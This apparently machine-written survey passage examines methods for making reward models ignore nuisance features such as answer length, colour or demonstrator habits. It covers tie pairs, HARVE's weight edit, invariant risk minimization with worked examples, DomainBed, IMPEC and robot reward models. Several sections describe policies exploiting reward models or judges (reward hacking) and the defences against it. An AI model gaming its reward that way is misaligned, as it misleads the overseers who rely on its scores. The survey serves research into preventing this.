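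A related problem is that the rewriting model decides case by case what counts as a nuisance. For the global-warming question, Gemini's list of qualities was accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, although the paper elsewhere gives formatting and length as typical nuisance features. Including format is reasonable here because the user asked for a table.

The tie pairs are meant to correct for these side effects. They repeat the original answer and its shorter, less clear version under an unrelated question, now with a tie label, so the difference in length should not affect the reward there. But the counterexample to RRM's proof applies here too, because a reward that favours length only in relevant answers satisfies these ties. Srivastava and colleagues describe something close to this when they explain that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content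 is relevant to the question.

They also tried ties between relevant answers. In one variant, the language model rewrites a rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style, and the rewrite and the preferred answer are labeled a tie. A simpler variant ties an answer to its own paraphrase. Adding any kind of tie gave better results than training on the upgrades and degradations alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, including its hard chat questions, but the variant that matches content and keeps style did best on reWordBench, which tests indifference directly. That fits the counterexample, because only ties between relevant answers penalize a model for preferring the longer of two equally good replies. However, these ties again depend on the rewriter, and the researchers found that it matched content imperfectly.

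Matched pairs can also correct a reward model after training. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a version that exploits the reward model, covering 13 patterns of exploitation, and reports severe failures on particular patterns across eight reward models. A scalar reward model computes its score as r = w · h, where h is the network's internal vector for the answer and w is a fixed list of weights. HARVE uses a small number of the pairs to find directions u₁, u₂, … in which h moves when an answer exploits the model. With those directions at right angles and of unit length, the edit is

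w′ = w − Σ over i of (w · uᵢ) uᵢ.

Moving along any uᵢ then leaves the score exactly unchanged, without any retraining. The paper reports that this method outperformed fine-tuning and preserved the models' general ability. The invariance is exact only for the directions found from the pairs, and the method also removes any information about quality along those directions.

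## Comparing environments to find what is stable

Most of the methods so far require someone to know the nuisance features, but invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs only a record of which source each example came from. If a feature predicts the label well in one source and less well in another, IRM treats it as a nuisance, even if nobody suspected it.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and illustrated it with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose that green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies by country, but cows have the same shape in both. Engineers normally shuffle all their pictures together before training, which removes the information about where each picture came from and so hides the evidence that grass is the less reliable sign.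 *Against All Likelihood* (2026) makes a similar case against pooled training, arguing that a model that fits its training data as closely as possible will use every correlation in the data, including the spurious ones.

### A worked example

Suppose each item has a label, 0 or 1, and two features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the environment where the model will be used. The two training environments are equally large, and both labels are equally common.

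| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Pooled training data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Training on the pooled data produces a classifier that relies on colour. If colour and shape err independently, colour is right about 1.9 times as often as shape when the two disagree, so the most accurate classifier on the pooled data ignores shape. It scores 85% in training and 10% at test.

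Training for the worst environment does not help, because colour's accuracy is 80% even in its worse environment, which is higher than shape's 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this kind of training amounts to pooling the environments with different weights. Domain confusion, which Stadie and colleagues used to remove information about camera angle, would not remove colour either, because each colour appears on half of the items in each training environment, so colour alone does not indicate which environment an item comes from.

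Colour is an unstable predictor because the probability of the label given colour differs between environments. If red stands for label 1, a red item has label 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single predicted probability for red items is right in both. The probability of the label given shape is 0.75 in both environments.

### The objective and its penalty

IRM turns this observation into a training objective. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the objective is

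minimize over Φ and w: Σ over e of Rᵉ(w∘Φ),

subject to: in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w.

In the example, a representation that keeps colour violates the constraint because the best classifier on top of it differs between the environments. A representation that keeps only shape satisfies the constraint. One that keeps nothing also satisfies it, but the loss term rules it out because its predictions are no better than chance.

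The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it means solving a separate training problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation, IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the score itself and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the score:

minimize over Φ: Σ over e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ].

The derivative shows whether stretching or shrinking all the scores would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, the fixed classifier is not the best one there, and the penalty is positive.

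For the two rules in the example, the penalty is easy to work out. Let a rule follow one feature, giving a score of a when the feature indicates label 1 and −a when it indicates label 0. If the feature agrees with the label with probability pₑ in environment e, the logistic loss gives

penalty in e = a² · ( σ(a) − pₑ )²,

where σ turns a score into a probability. For shape, a = log 3 makes σ(a) equal to 0.75, so the penalty is zero in both environments. For colour, σ(a) cannot equal 0.9 and 0.8 at once, so the penalty reaches zero only at a = 0, where the rule ignores colour.

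Whether training removes the shortcut depends on the penalty strength λ. The best pooled rule uses both features to set its confidence, although colour always decides the prediction. Its losses in the two environments add up to 0.71, against 1.12 for shape alone, while its penalties add up to only about 0.007. Shape alone therefore has the lower total only if λ exceeds about 62. A smaller λ leaves the shortcut in place, and the engineer cannot tell from the training data that it was too small.

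IRM also differs from the penalties that chatbot developers apply to length. The unconditional MMD penalty requires scores to have the same distribution at every length, whereas IRM lets the distribution vary between environments as long as a given score means the same thing in each. Arjovsky and colleagues show why this matters with an example in which X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y causes X₂. The environments differ in how widely X₁ varies. The coefficient for predicting Y from X₁ is 1 in every environment, but a method that matches distributions would discard X₁ because its spread changes.

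### Coloured digits and other shortcuts

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits, using the same percentages as in the worked example. They labelled digits up to 4 as 0 and higher digits as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Next, they coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label in 80%, 90% and 10% of the images in the three environments. They trained small neural networks ten times with each method.

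| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% (± 2.5) |
| Pooled training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy of a model trained without colour, even though nothing in its training marked colour as the problem. Its accuracy was still about four points lower in testing than in training, so the network had kept a little of the colour signal. The researchers suspect there were too few images with extreme scores to estimate the penalty well. Their proof that stability across the training environments carries over to new ones covers only linear models, and it requires enough sufficiently different environments. Later work, such as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), addresses nonlinear models.

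The method can also work on text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, trained a linear classifier on the output of a fixed language model, once with pooled data and once with IRM, so that only the objective differed. They created shortcuts by inserting words that usually matched the label, by having a hidden common cause influence both the label and an inserted feature, or by selecting examples so that a feature already in the text correlated with the label. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and was reversed at test.

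Across three data sets of book reviews, news articles and film plots, IRM was more accurate than pooled training in all nine combinations when the shortcut was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it was less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 points, as expected, because it gives up a feature that does predict the label there. A complete reversal is the hardest possible test for pooled training, so the gains would be smaller if the shortcut changed less.

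These experiments also used environments designed to expose the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues review earlier work on language and find mixed results for IRM. In one study of whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped only a little when the environments were different genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in the prevalence of a known bias. An engineer who can build such environments already suspects the bias, which removes much of the method's advantage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a spurious feature also looks invariant if the environments do not vary the right nuisance factor. In the toy-box case, splitting the comparisons by annotator or by day would not help, because the large box is always red.

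Grunenwald and colleagues also tried shortcuts that carry meaning, such as actors' names in film texts, and found that the penalty's strength then needs careful calibration. The same problem arises when length correlates with quality.

### Demonstrators as environments

Expert demonstrations can often be grouped by demonstrator. Ovinnikov and colleagues used this grouping to apply IRM to inverse reinforcement learning. They treat each demonstrator as an environment and assume that all of them perform the same task nearly optimally, each with some preferences of their own. Unlike one demonstrator's favourite route, the shared goal should then explain everyone's behaviour. They note that demonstrations gathered under different physics or from different starting positions could also serve as environments.

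Their penalty has a simple form in the maximum-entropy model, where an expert produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(r(τ)) / Z. Write the reward as r(τ) = ψ · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is a list of features that a neural network computes and ψ is a list of weights. The average log-probability of the recordings of demonstrator e is then

Lᵉ = E over e's recordings of [ψ · φ(τ)] − log Z.

IRM's penalty is the squared length of the derivative of Lᵉ with respect to ψ. The derivative of the first term is the average of φ in the recordings. Since Z is the sum of exp(ψ · φ(τ)) over all trajectories, the derivative of log Z is

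(1/Z) · Σ over τ of φ(τ) · exp(ψ · φ(τ)).

Here exp(ψ · φ(τ)) / Z is the probability of τ under the model, so the sum is the average of φ over the model's own trajectories. The penalty is therefore

‖ E over e's recordings of [φ(τ)] − E over the model's trajectories of [φ(τ)] ‖².

The penalty is the squared gap between a feature's frequency in one demonstrator's recordings and its expected frequency under the model. Ordinary maximum-entropy training closes this gap for the pooled recordings, while the penalty pushes training to close it for each demonstrator separately.

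Suppose one demonstrator always takes the left path, another always takes the right, and one feature records whether a trajectory goes left. The feature's average is 1 for the first demonstrator and 0 for the second, so the model's single average cannot equal both. Training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the feature until it no longer affects the reward. A feature that records whether a trajectory reaches the goal averages 1 for both demonstrators, so it incurs no penalty if the model's trajectories also reach the goal.

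In the first experiment, an agent travels across a grid from the bottom left corner to the top right. Ovinnikov and colleagues generated three groups of expert trajectories that follow different routes. The groups are very unequal in size, and they give the sizes as 40, 10 and 1 in the text but 400, 25 and 3 in a caption. Without the penalty, the learned reward overfitted the recorded routes, and penalizing large weights did not prevent this. With the penalty, the reward reflected all three routes, and a stronger penalty improved it further.

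A second grid had five groups of 50 trajectories, all moving horizontally towards a goal. The researchers also tried Lipschitz smoothing on this grid, which limits how steeply the reward can change with its input. Smoothing produced a simpler reward, but it did not increase in the direction that all the experts travelled. With the invariance penalty, the reward did increase in that direction. The evidence from both grids consists of pictures of the learned rewards. The researchers suggest that the invariant reward would still work with added obstacles, but they report no test of this.

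### Retraining under changed physics

For simulated robots, Ovinnikov and colleagues use a discriminator reward and apply the penalty to the discriminator's loss for each demonstrator. They prove that the two penalties agree when the policy's trajectories have the same distribution as the model's. These distributions match only at the end of successful training, so the penalty is approximate for most of the run.

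The experiments tested the method on five simulated running and walking tasks, with 10 expert trajectories for each. The experts were pretrained policies, with random noise added to about 30% of their actions to create variety. This is a weaker kind of diversity than the method is meant to handle. Random noise does not give an expert settled habits, such as a favourite route, so the results don't show how the penalty would handle several people who have them.

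They learned a reward from these recordings, froze it, changed the simulator's physics and trained a new policy from scratch for a million steps on the frozen reward alone. They then measured the new policy with the true reward. The next table gives the results under altered body masses for AIRL, an adversarial method designed to recover a reusable reward. Each result is an average over five random seeds, with the reported spread after ±.

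| Task | Expert | No penalty | Lipschitz smoothing | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 ± 1,716 | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 ± 527 | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 |
| Hopper | 3,120 ± 524 | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 ± 2,020 | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 ± 2,064 | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 |

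Without a penalty, the learned reward was useless for training a new policy on Walker2d and Hopper. With the invariance penalty, the new policy matched or exceeded the expert's average on four of the five tasks. The researchers repeated the test with altered joint ranges, motor ranges and friction, and with two other adversarial methods, GAIL and MEIRL. The invariance penalty gave the highest average in 55 of the 60 combinations of task, method and altered parameter.

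This test is demanding because the policy started from scratch and had a million steps to find errors in the reward, the same number that Tien and colleagues allowed when most of their policies failed. The penalty made no significant difference while the reward and the original policy were training against each other. Its benefit appeared only when a new policy learned from the frozen reward, so an engineer who checked only the original training would have missed it.

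But much of the gain does not depend on comparing demonstrators. Lipschitz smoothing uses no information about who made which recording, yet it did slightly better than the invariance penalty on Hopper and achieved about 96% of the penalty's improvement on HalfCheetah and about 81% on Walker2d. On those tasks the unpenalized reward probably failed mainly because it was too jagged for a policy to learn from, which any smoothing would fix. On Ant, smoothing achieved about half of the improvement, and on Humanoid it made the reward much worse, so the invariance penalty must do something beyond smoothing. The paper also describes evaluating combinations of the two penalties, so some of the results for the invariance penalty may include smoothing.

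The main weakness is how λ was chosen. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and reported the best for each task, apparently judged by the same true reward as the results. For Lipschitz smoothing they tried only 1 and 10. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the reported average. If the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, a spread of 1,000 makes each average uncertain by about 450 points, and the best of four equally good settings would look about 450 points better than it is. This inflation cannot explain the improvement of over 4,000 points on Walker2d, but it could explain the gap of 89 points between the two penalties on HalfCheetah.

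Some other results are even noisier. With GAIL, the invariance penalty raised the Humanoid score from 123 ± 72 to 550 ± 1,692. That spread is three times the average, so perhaps one lucky run produced most of the gain. The improvement was clearer with MEIRL on Walker2d, where the score rose from 169 ± 345 to 2,520 ± 994. On Ant, MEIRL did not get the robot to move with or without a penalty.

The researchers say the need to tune λ is the main limitation on applying the method. An engineer moving a reward to a new robot has no true reward there for comparing four settings of λ, and the best setting may differ between tasks. The researchers also call causally invariant features overly conservative. A related problem arises if some demonstrators are more skilled than others. A careful worker folds the corners of a sheet and a hasty one doesn't, so corner-folding varies between them just as a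 favourite route does, and the penalty would reduce its influence on the reward. The assumption that everyone performs the task nearly optimally excludes this case, but real recordings may not satisfy it.

### Imitation without a reward

The same kind of data can train a policy directly. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) uses recordings from several environments to train a policy that should work in a new one. The method learns only from the recordings because it is meant for settings such as healthcare, where nobody can let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

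They assume that every observation combines a state s, which has the same meaning and dynamics in every environment, with noise η, whose behaviour is specific to each environment. The expert's actions depend only on s. A driver, for example, responds to the road and the other cars, while the weather and the scenery vary. The environments must differ in η for the method to separate it from s, and they must not alter anything the expert responds to. The researchers also assume that the recordings include everything that influenced the expert.

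The method learns one representation of s for all environments and a separate representation of η for each. It trains them to share as little information as possible while still jointly predicting how the observations change over time. The policy uses only s. A further term keeps the policy near situations the expert visited, because there are no expert examples elsewhere.

Bica and colleagues also tried adding the IRMv1 penalty to existing imitation methods and found that in general this was "not good enough". They attribute this to IRM treating each example separately and ignoring how an action affects later states. This is less of a problem for Ovinnikov and colleagues, who apply the penalty to a reward and then use a separate stage of reinforcement learning to account for the consequences of actions. A reward is also more useful than an imitation policy when the physics change. For example,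 a robot with a heavier body needs different movements to run, and a new policy can learn them from the old reward, while an imitation policy can only copy the old movements.

### Groups found automatically

Chatbot training data seldom come divided into environments that differ in the ways invariance training needs. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the training program find the groups. It builds on risk extrapolation, a relative of IRM that compares losses across environments rather than best classifiers. In the worked example, a rule that follows shape has a loss of 0.56 in both training environments. The best rule that follows colour alone has a loss of 0.34 in one and 0.51 in the other, so a penalty on the variance of the losses counts against it.

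Zheng and colleagues apply this idea to the policy during reinforcement learning. A small classifier sorts the policy's answers into two groups, and training adjusts it so that the average return, meaning the total reward, differs as much as possible between them. The policy then trains to maximize

average return − β · (variance of the average returns of the groups).

Training alternates between the classifier and the policy, so the groups change as the policy improves. In practice, one group contains prompts on which the policy's reward rises quickly, and the other contains difficult ones. Without the variance term, the policy tends to gain reward mainly on the easy prompts.

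Reinforcement learning for chatbots normally penalizes the policy for moving too far from the starting model, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. Zheng and colleagues also use the groups to scale this penalty, multiplying it by the probability that an answer belongs to the high-return group. The policy therefore has less freedom to exploit the reward model where it already scores well, and more freedom to explore on difficult prompts.

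The experiments tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, with a fixed penalty for diverging from the starting model. GPT-4 compared the two policies' answers. Each cell in the next table gives the method's win and loss percentages against the baseline, and the rest are ties.

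| Test prompts | Full method | Without the variance term | Without the adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40.4 won, 25.9 lost | 31.1 won, 30.1 lost | 35.2 won, 28.5 lost |
| Requests for help | 29.5 won, 6.7 lost | 23.4 won, 19.5 lost | 24.6 won, 9.2 lost |
| Summaries | 34.1 won, 17.7 lost | 29.3 won, 24.4 lost | 31.3 won, 22.9 lost |

The variance term contributes more than the adaptive penalty on all three sets of prompts. Human judges gave similar results. Against DPO on harmful requests, however, the method had no advantage, winning 29.6% of comparisons and losing 29.5%. Against a PPO policy with no penalty, it lost 32.2% of comparisons on the original summarization data but 12.8% on news articles, which came from a different source than the training data.

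None of this changes the reward model, which Zheng and colleagues train as usual on pooled preference pairs. If that model rewards length, a policy that gives long answers to every prompt receives a high return in both groups, and the variance term stays small. The method guards against uneven performance across prompts, but its success does not show that the reward has become invariant to anything. The groups and the returns both come from the reward model's scores, so a nuisance feature that raises all scores equally creates no difference between the groups.

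### Environments in recent work on preferences

Researchers have continued to apply these ideas more often to problems related to reward modelling than to reward models themselves. *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) applies IRM to recommender systems, treating different kinds of user behaviour as environments to learn the preferences common to all of them. This resembles learning a reward from several groups of raters, but the model is used to recommend items, not to train a policy.

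For chatbots, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, want a policy to treat the same harmful request in the same way however someone words it. Their environments are different forms of one request, such as a multiple-choice question whose answer a program can check and an open-ended prompt that a less reliable language model has to judge. They start from risk extrapolation:

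average over contexts c of R_c + λ · (variance of R_c over contexts),

where R_c is the negative of the expected reward in context c.

This penalty has a flaw when some contexts have more reliable rewards than others. If a policy earns 0.9 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended prompts, training can reduce the variance by improving the open-ended answers or by making the multiple-choice answers worse. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient does push in both directions. Their alternative is to treat the checkable context as an anchor and penalize

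Σ over the other contexts of ( R_c − R_anchor )²,

with R_anchor held constant when the program computes the gradient. Training can then close the gap only by changing the open-ended behaviour. When open-ended rewards fall below the anchor's, the penalty strengthens the updates that improve them. When they rise above it, which may mean that the policy is exploiting the judge, the penalty works against the answers that earned them.

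Wang and colleagues report that, in tests covering safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the method raised accuracy across groups of related prompts by 12.71% and consistency on new kinds of prompts by 33.49%. Comparing contexts makes sense only if the program's checks and the judge's scores are on the same scale and the two forms of a request are equally hard. Open-ended answers to a mathematics problem may deserve a lower average score than multiple-choice answers because they can't be guessed. The method also needs an anchor, which is easier to construct for arithmetic than for a request for advice.

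As with Zheng and colleagues' method, the penalty acts on the policy. There seems to be no published reward model for chatbots that learns from preference pairs with IRM's own penalty, although the formula is simple. Let d be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. Differentiating the Bradley-Terry loss with the scores multiplied by w gives a penalty for each environment e of

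( E over pairs from e of [ d · σ(−d) ] )².

The quantity in the brackets is positive for pairs that the model ranks correctly and negative for pairs it ranks wrongly. The positive and negative terms balance when scaling the scores up or down would not improve the fit to the choices made in environment e. The environments could be groups of raters or data sets from different companies. If one group prefers the longer answer in 70% of otherwise equal pairs and another in 55%, the same reward for length cannot balance the terms in both groups, and the penalty would push the model away from rewarding length.

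If both groups prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, the IRM penalty does not discourage the model from rewarding length. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that when people produce labels by looking at the input, the link between input and label is often stable across environments, which favours ordinary pooled training. Chatbot preferences are labels of this kind, so a shared taste for long or flattering answers would be as stable as the preference for correct ones, and IRM would keep both.

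## Broader data and pretrained models instead of invariance objectives

Many engineers doubt that reward models need a special objective. They attribute shortcuts to gaps in the data, and expect the ordinary loss to stop favouring a shortcut if the developer gathers examples from more rooms, robots and raters, or starts from a large model whose pretraining already covered them. Tien and colleagues also called for better data coverage after their robot policies failed.

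The worked example with shape and colour, in which ordinary training followed colour, supports this view. If we add a third training environment of the same size, where colour matches the label only half the time, colour's accuracy on the pooled data falls to 73.3%, just below shape's 75%. The most accurate rule then follows shape whenever the two disagree, so ERM scores 75% in the test environment without a penalty or a λ to tune.

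The result is weaker for a reward model, because a policy responds to the size of the score and not only to its sign. In the same example, the best-fitting score is ±1.10 for shape plus ±1.01 for colour, so a policy that can repaint an object gains almost as much as one that gets the shape right. With ten such environments instead of one, the colour term falls to ±0.23, but a policy that can easily change the colour still gains by doing so.

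### Ordinary training with equal tuning

The best-known evidence for ordinary training comes from image classification. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for algorithms that train on several sources of data and are tested on a source they have never seen. New algorithms for this problem appeared every year, each evaluated with different data sets, networks and tuning procedures, so it was hard to tell whether an improvement came from the algorithm.

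DomainBed has seven image data sets, including Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits. Its first release compared nine algorithms, among them ERM, IRM, domain confusion and a method that matches feature distributions with the MMD. For each data set, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each source in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the one held out. They tried each algorithm with 20 random choices of its settings, such as the penalty strength λ. They ran the study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

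They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-domain validation** keeps the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training sources.
- **Leave-one-domain-out** holds out each training source in turn, averages the accuracy on the held-out sources, and retrains the best setting on all of them.
- **Oracle selection** keeps the setting that does best on data from the test source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed one look per setting and don't regard the results as a valid benchmark, because a real user has no such data.

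In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best algorithms across the data sets. It also beat the best earlier published averages, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, which mixes photographs with art, cartoons and sketches, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Ovinnikov and colleagues' invariance penalty is incomplete by this standard, since they apparently chose λ for each task using the true reward, which amounts to oracle selection.

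The ERM in this comparison did have some built-in invariances, however. Except on the digits, it started from a large pretrained image network and trained on images that were randomly cropped, mirrored, recoloured and sometimes turned grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit both the network and the augmentation for the result. They did not augment the digits because they thought that transformations such as rotation would use too much prior knowledge.

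Most of the data sets also lack the problem that IRM was designed for, because in six of the seven the source changes how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its label. Only the coloured digits contain a shortcut that reverses, and there the selection rule can decide the outcome. In the worked example, colour scores 85% on validation data from the two training environments and shape scores 75%, so the first rule rejects every setting that removes the shortcut. Leave-one-domain-out rejects them too, because colour still scores 80% or 90% on whichever training environment it holds out. DomainBed is therefore strong evidence that ERM is hard to beat when a new source only looks different, but it is weak evidence about how ERM compares when a shortcut reverses.

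Specialized methods have since reported gains under DomainBed's training and evaluation procedure. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) uses the MMD to match the whole distribution of losses between sources. On five benchmarks, it reports consistent improvements over methods that compare only average losses, and a large improvement over methods that match features. It also reports a loss of accuracy on one data set, which it attributes to overfitting. The method's designers ran this comparison themselves, so it lacks the neutrality that made DomainBed persuasive.

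### Choosing comparisons that expose the shortcut

Collecting more data of every kind is expensive, so a developer may do better by choosing which examples to label. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies a learner that has a fixed set of recordings and can ask a person only a limited number of questions about them. Its benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six small grid-world tasks with built-in shortcuts.

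In three tasks, the agent walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there ends with still water, so a reward model can learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. In the other three tasks, the shortcut is the goal's usual position or the key's usual colour, which holds in 90% of training episodes but can vary at test time.

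Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps the recordings in a chain sorted from best to worst, in which equally good recordings share a place. The reward model is a Bayesian neural network, which maintains a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. At each step, IMPEC does the following:

1. It picks the recording whose place in the chain would most reduce the uncertainty about the weights.
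2. It finds that place by asking the person to compare the recording with a few others, much as a card player inserts a card into a sorted hand.
3. It derives a preference label between this recording and every other one in the chain.

The last step turns a small number of comparisons into many labelled pairs. Sorting 100 recordings takes fewer than 600 comparisons and yields up to 4,950 pairs. The next table gives the average true return of policies trained on the learned rewards, with the spread over five runs. The two rival methods also choose informative questions, but they evaluate one pair at a time.

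| Task | Standard preference learning | Information gain per pair | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 ± 8.20 | 7.33 ± 9.98 | 14.66 ± 8.41 | 18.13 ± 2.15 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 ± 6.56 | 5.34 ± 6.75 | 4.06 ± 6.03 | 11.78 ± 2.82 |
| Lava | 8.70 ± 12.83 | 13.33 ± 8.35 | 9.75 ± 9.39 | 17.65 ± 1.97 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 ± 1.26 | 3.60 ± 1.52 | 4.66 ± 2.53 | 7.21 ± 2.20 |
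| Fetch the key | 10.60 ± 2.85 | 9.93 ± 2.47 | 10.80 ± 1.51 | 11.52 ± 1.17 |
| Go to the door | 1.58 ± 0.31 | 1.55 ± 0.48 | 1.68 ± 0.71 | 1.67 ± 0.53 |

The spreads are large because in some runs the reward model learned the shortcut and the policy pursued it, while in others the reward model learned the goal. IMPEC helped mainly by reducing the number of bad runs. Five runs per method is thin evidence, and Chen and colleagues call it not particularly strong, with p-values of up to 0.1. No method did well on the door task. The simulated person also made few mistakes, which matters because one wrong answer during sorting can misplace a recording relative to many others.

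IMPEC doesn't need a list of nuisance features, but it depends on what the recordings contain. If no recording shows still water away from the goal, no ordering of the recordings can distinguish between the two explanations.

### One reward model for many robots

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) uses the broad-data approach to train one reward model for many robots, starting from vision-language models pretrained on images and text from the internet. The model receives the instruction and a video of a robot's attempt, then rates the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

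The videos come from two collections. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and nearly all of the usable ones show success. RoboArena contains scored attempts, good and bad, on a single type of robot. A reward model trained mostly on successes gets few examples that deserve a low score, so Lee and colleagues turned successful examples into failed ones in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, so that the robot only partly carried out the instruction. A second model checked each new example, and the final training set had 45,072 examples.

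Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on the benchmark, which has 2,831 episodes with human-verified scores. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores.

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the starting point of RoboReward 8B | 0.892 |
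| Qwen3-VL 4B, the starting point of RoboReward 4B | 1.032 |

GPT-5 mini came within 0.026 points of the best model without any training on these data, which is a good result for pretraining. The trained model also had an advantage, because Lee and colleagues separated the training and test sets by task description but not by robot or scene.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of recordings from Austin and 1.366 on one from Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all the models on one Berkeley set, 0.395, but 1.394 on another. RoboReward 8B also had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot in Tokyo. On a five-point scale, an error of 1.4 is enough to confuse a near miss with a largely failed attempt. Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent.

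Lee and colleagues then removed parts of the training data for the 4B model. Without the constructed failures, the error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, which is worse than the pretrained model's 1.032 before any robot training. The added successes from many robots, together with RoboArena's real failures, therefore made the model worse on average, though the error on RoboArena's own episodes hardly changed. The gain from broad data depended on examples that hold the video fixed and vary the task, which are contrasting pairs like those Crome builds for text. Lee and colleagues compare models and data mixtures but never add an invariance term to the same data, so their results don't rule out that such a term would help.

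They also used the reward model to train a real robot arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that had learned from demonstrations.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap on the first task is ten successes for RoboReward against fifteen for a person. In simulation, too, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Tien and colleagues found that a more accurate model could produce a worse policy, but both findings can hold. Lee and colleagues compared checkpoints across a wide range of accuracy, including the untrained base model, and accuracy can separate poor reward models from good ones and still fail to rank the good ones.

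### Rewards in scenes that training left out

*RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward with world models, networks that learn from video to predict what a camera will show next. One world model generates a picture of the finished task from the first image and the instruction. The reward increases as the current image becomes more similar to that picture, with a bonus when a second world model predicts that the task is complete.

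They compared this reward with three others on a successful pick-and-place run in an unfamiliar scene. The world-model reward worked well, as did the rule-based reward, which the simulator computes from the exact positions of objects. A reward read from a video model's internal features did worse, and a separate small network that judged the images did worst. They plotted only one curve per reward for that single run, so the comparison can't show whether any learned reward would give a low score to a failure.

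The results for policies are more extensive but harder to interpret. After training in the world model, a robot policy called OpenVLA picked and placed objects in unfamiliar scenes 84.1% of the time, compared with 54.5% after training in an ordinary simulator with the rule-based reward. For pulling, the success rates were 85.8% and 39.6%. In familiar scenes, the two policies were within three percentage points of each other on all four tasks.

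The rule-based reward is equally correct in every scene, so poor reward generalization can't explain the gap. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that the policy practises in several environments at once in the world model but in only one in the simulator. The experiment is good evidence that varied practice helps, and it supports the world-model reward mainly as a convenient way to provide that practice without writing a rule for each scene.

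### Inferring the intent behind a demonstration

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a pretrained model without retraining the reward. In its main example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush into a bag for an art class. The learned reward has no sensible value for modelling clay, which the robot has never seen. A program that matches objects by appearance may treat a scrubbing brush as the paintbrush, and one that compares names may choose a toothbrush.

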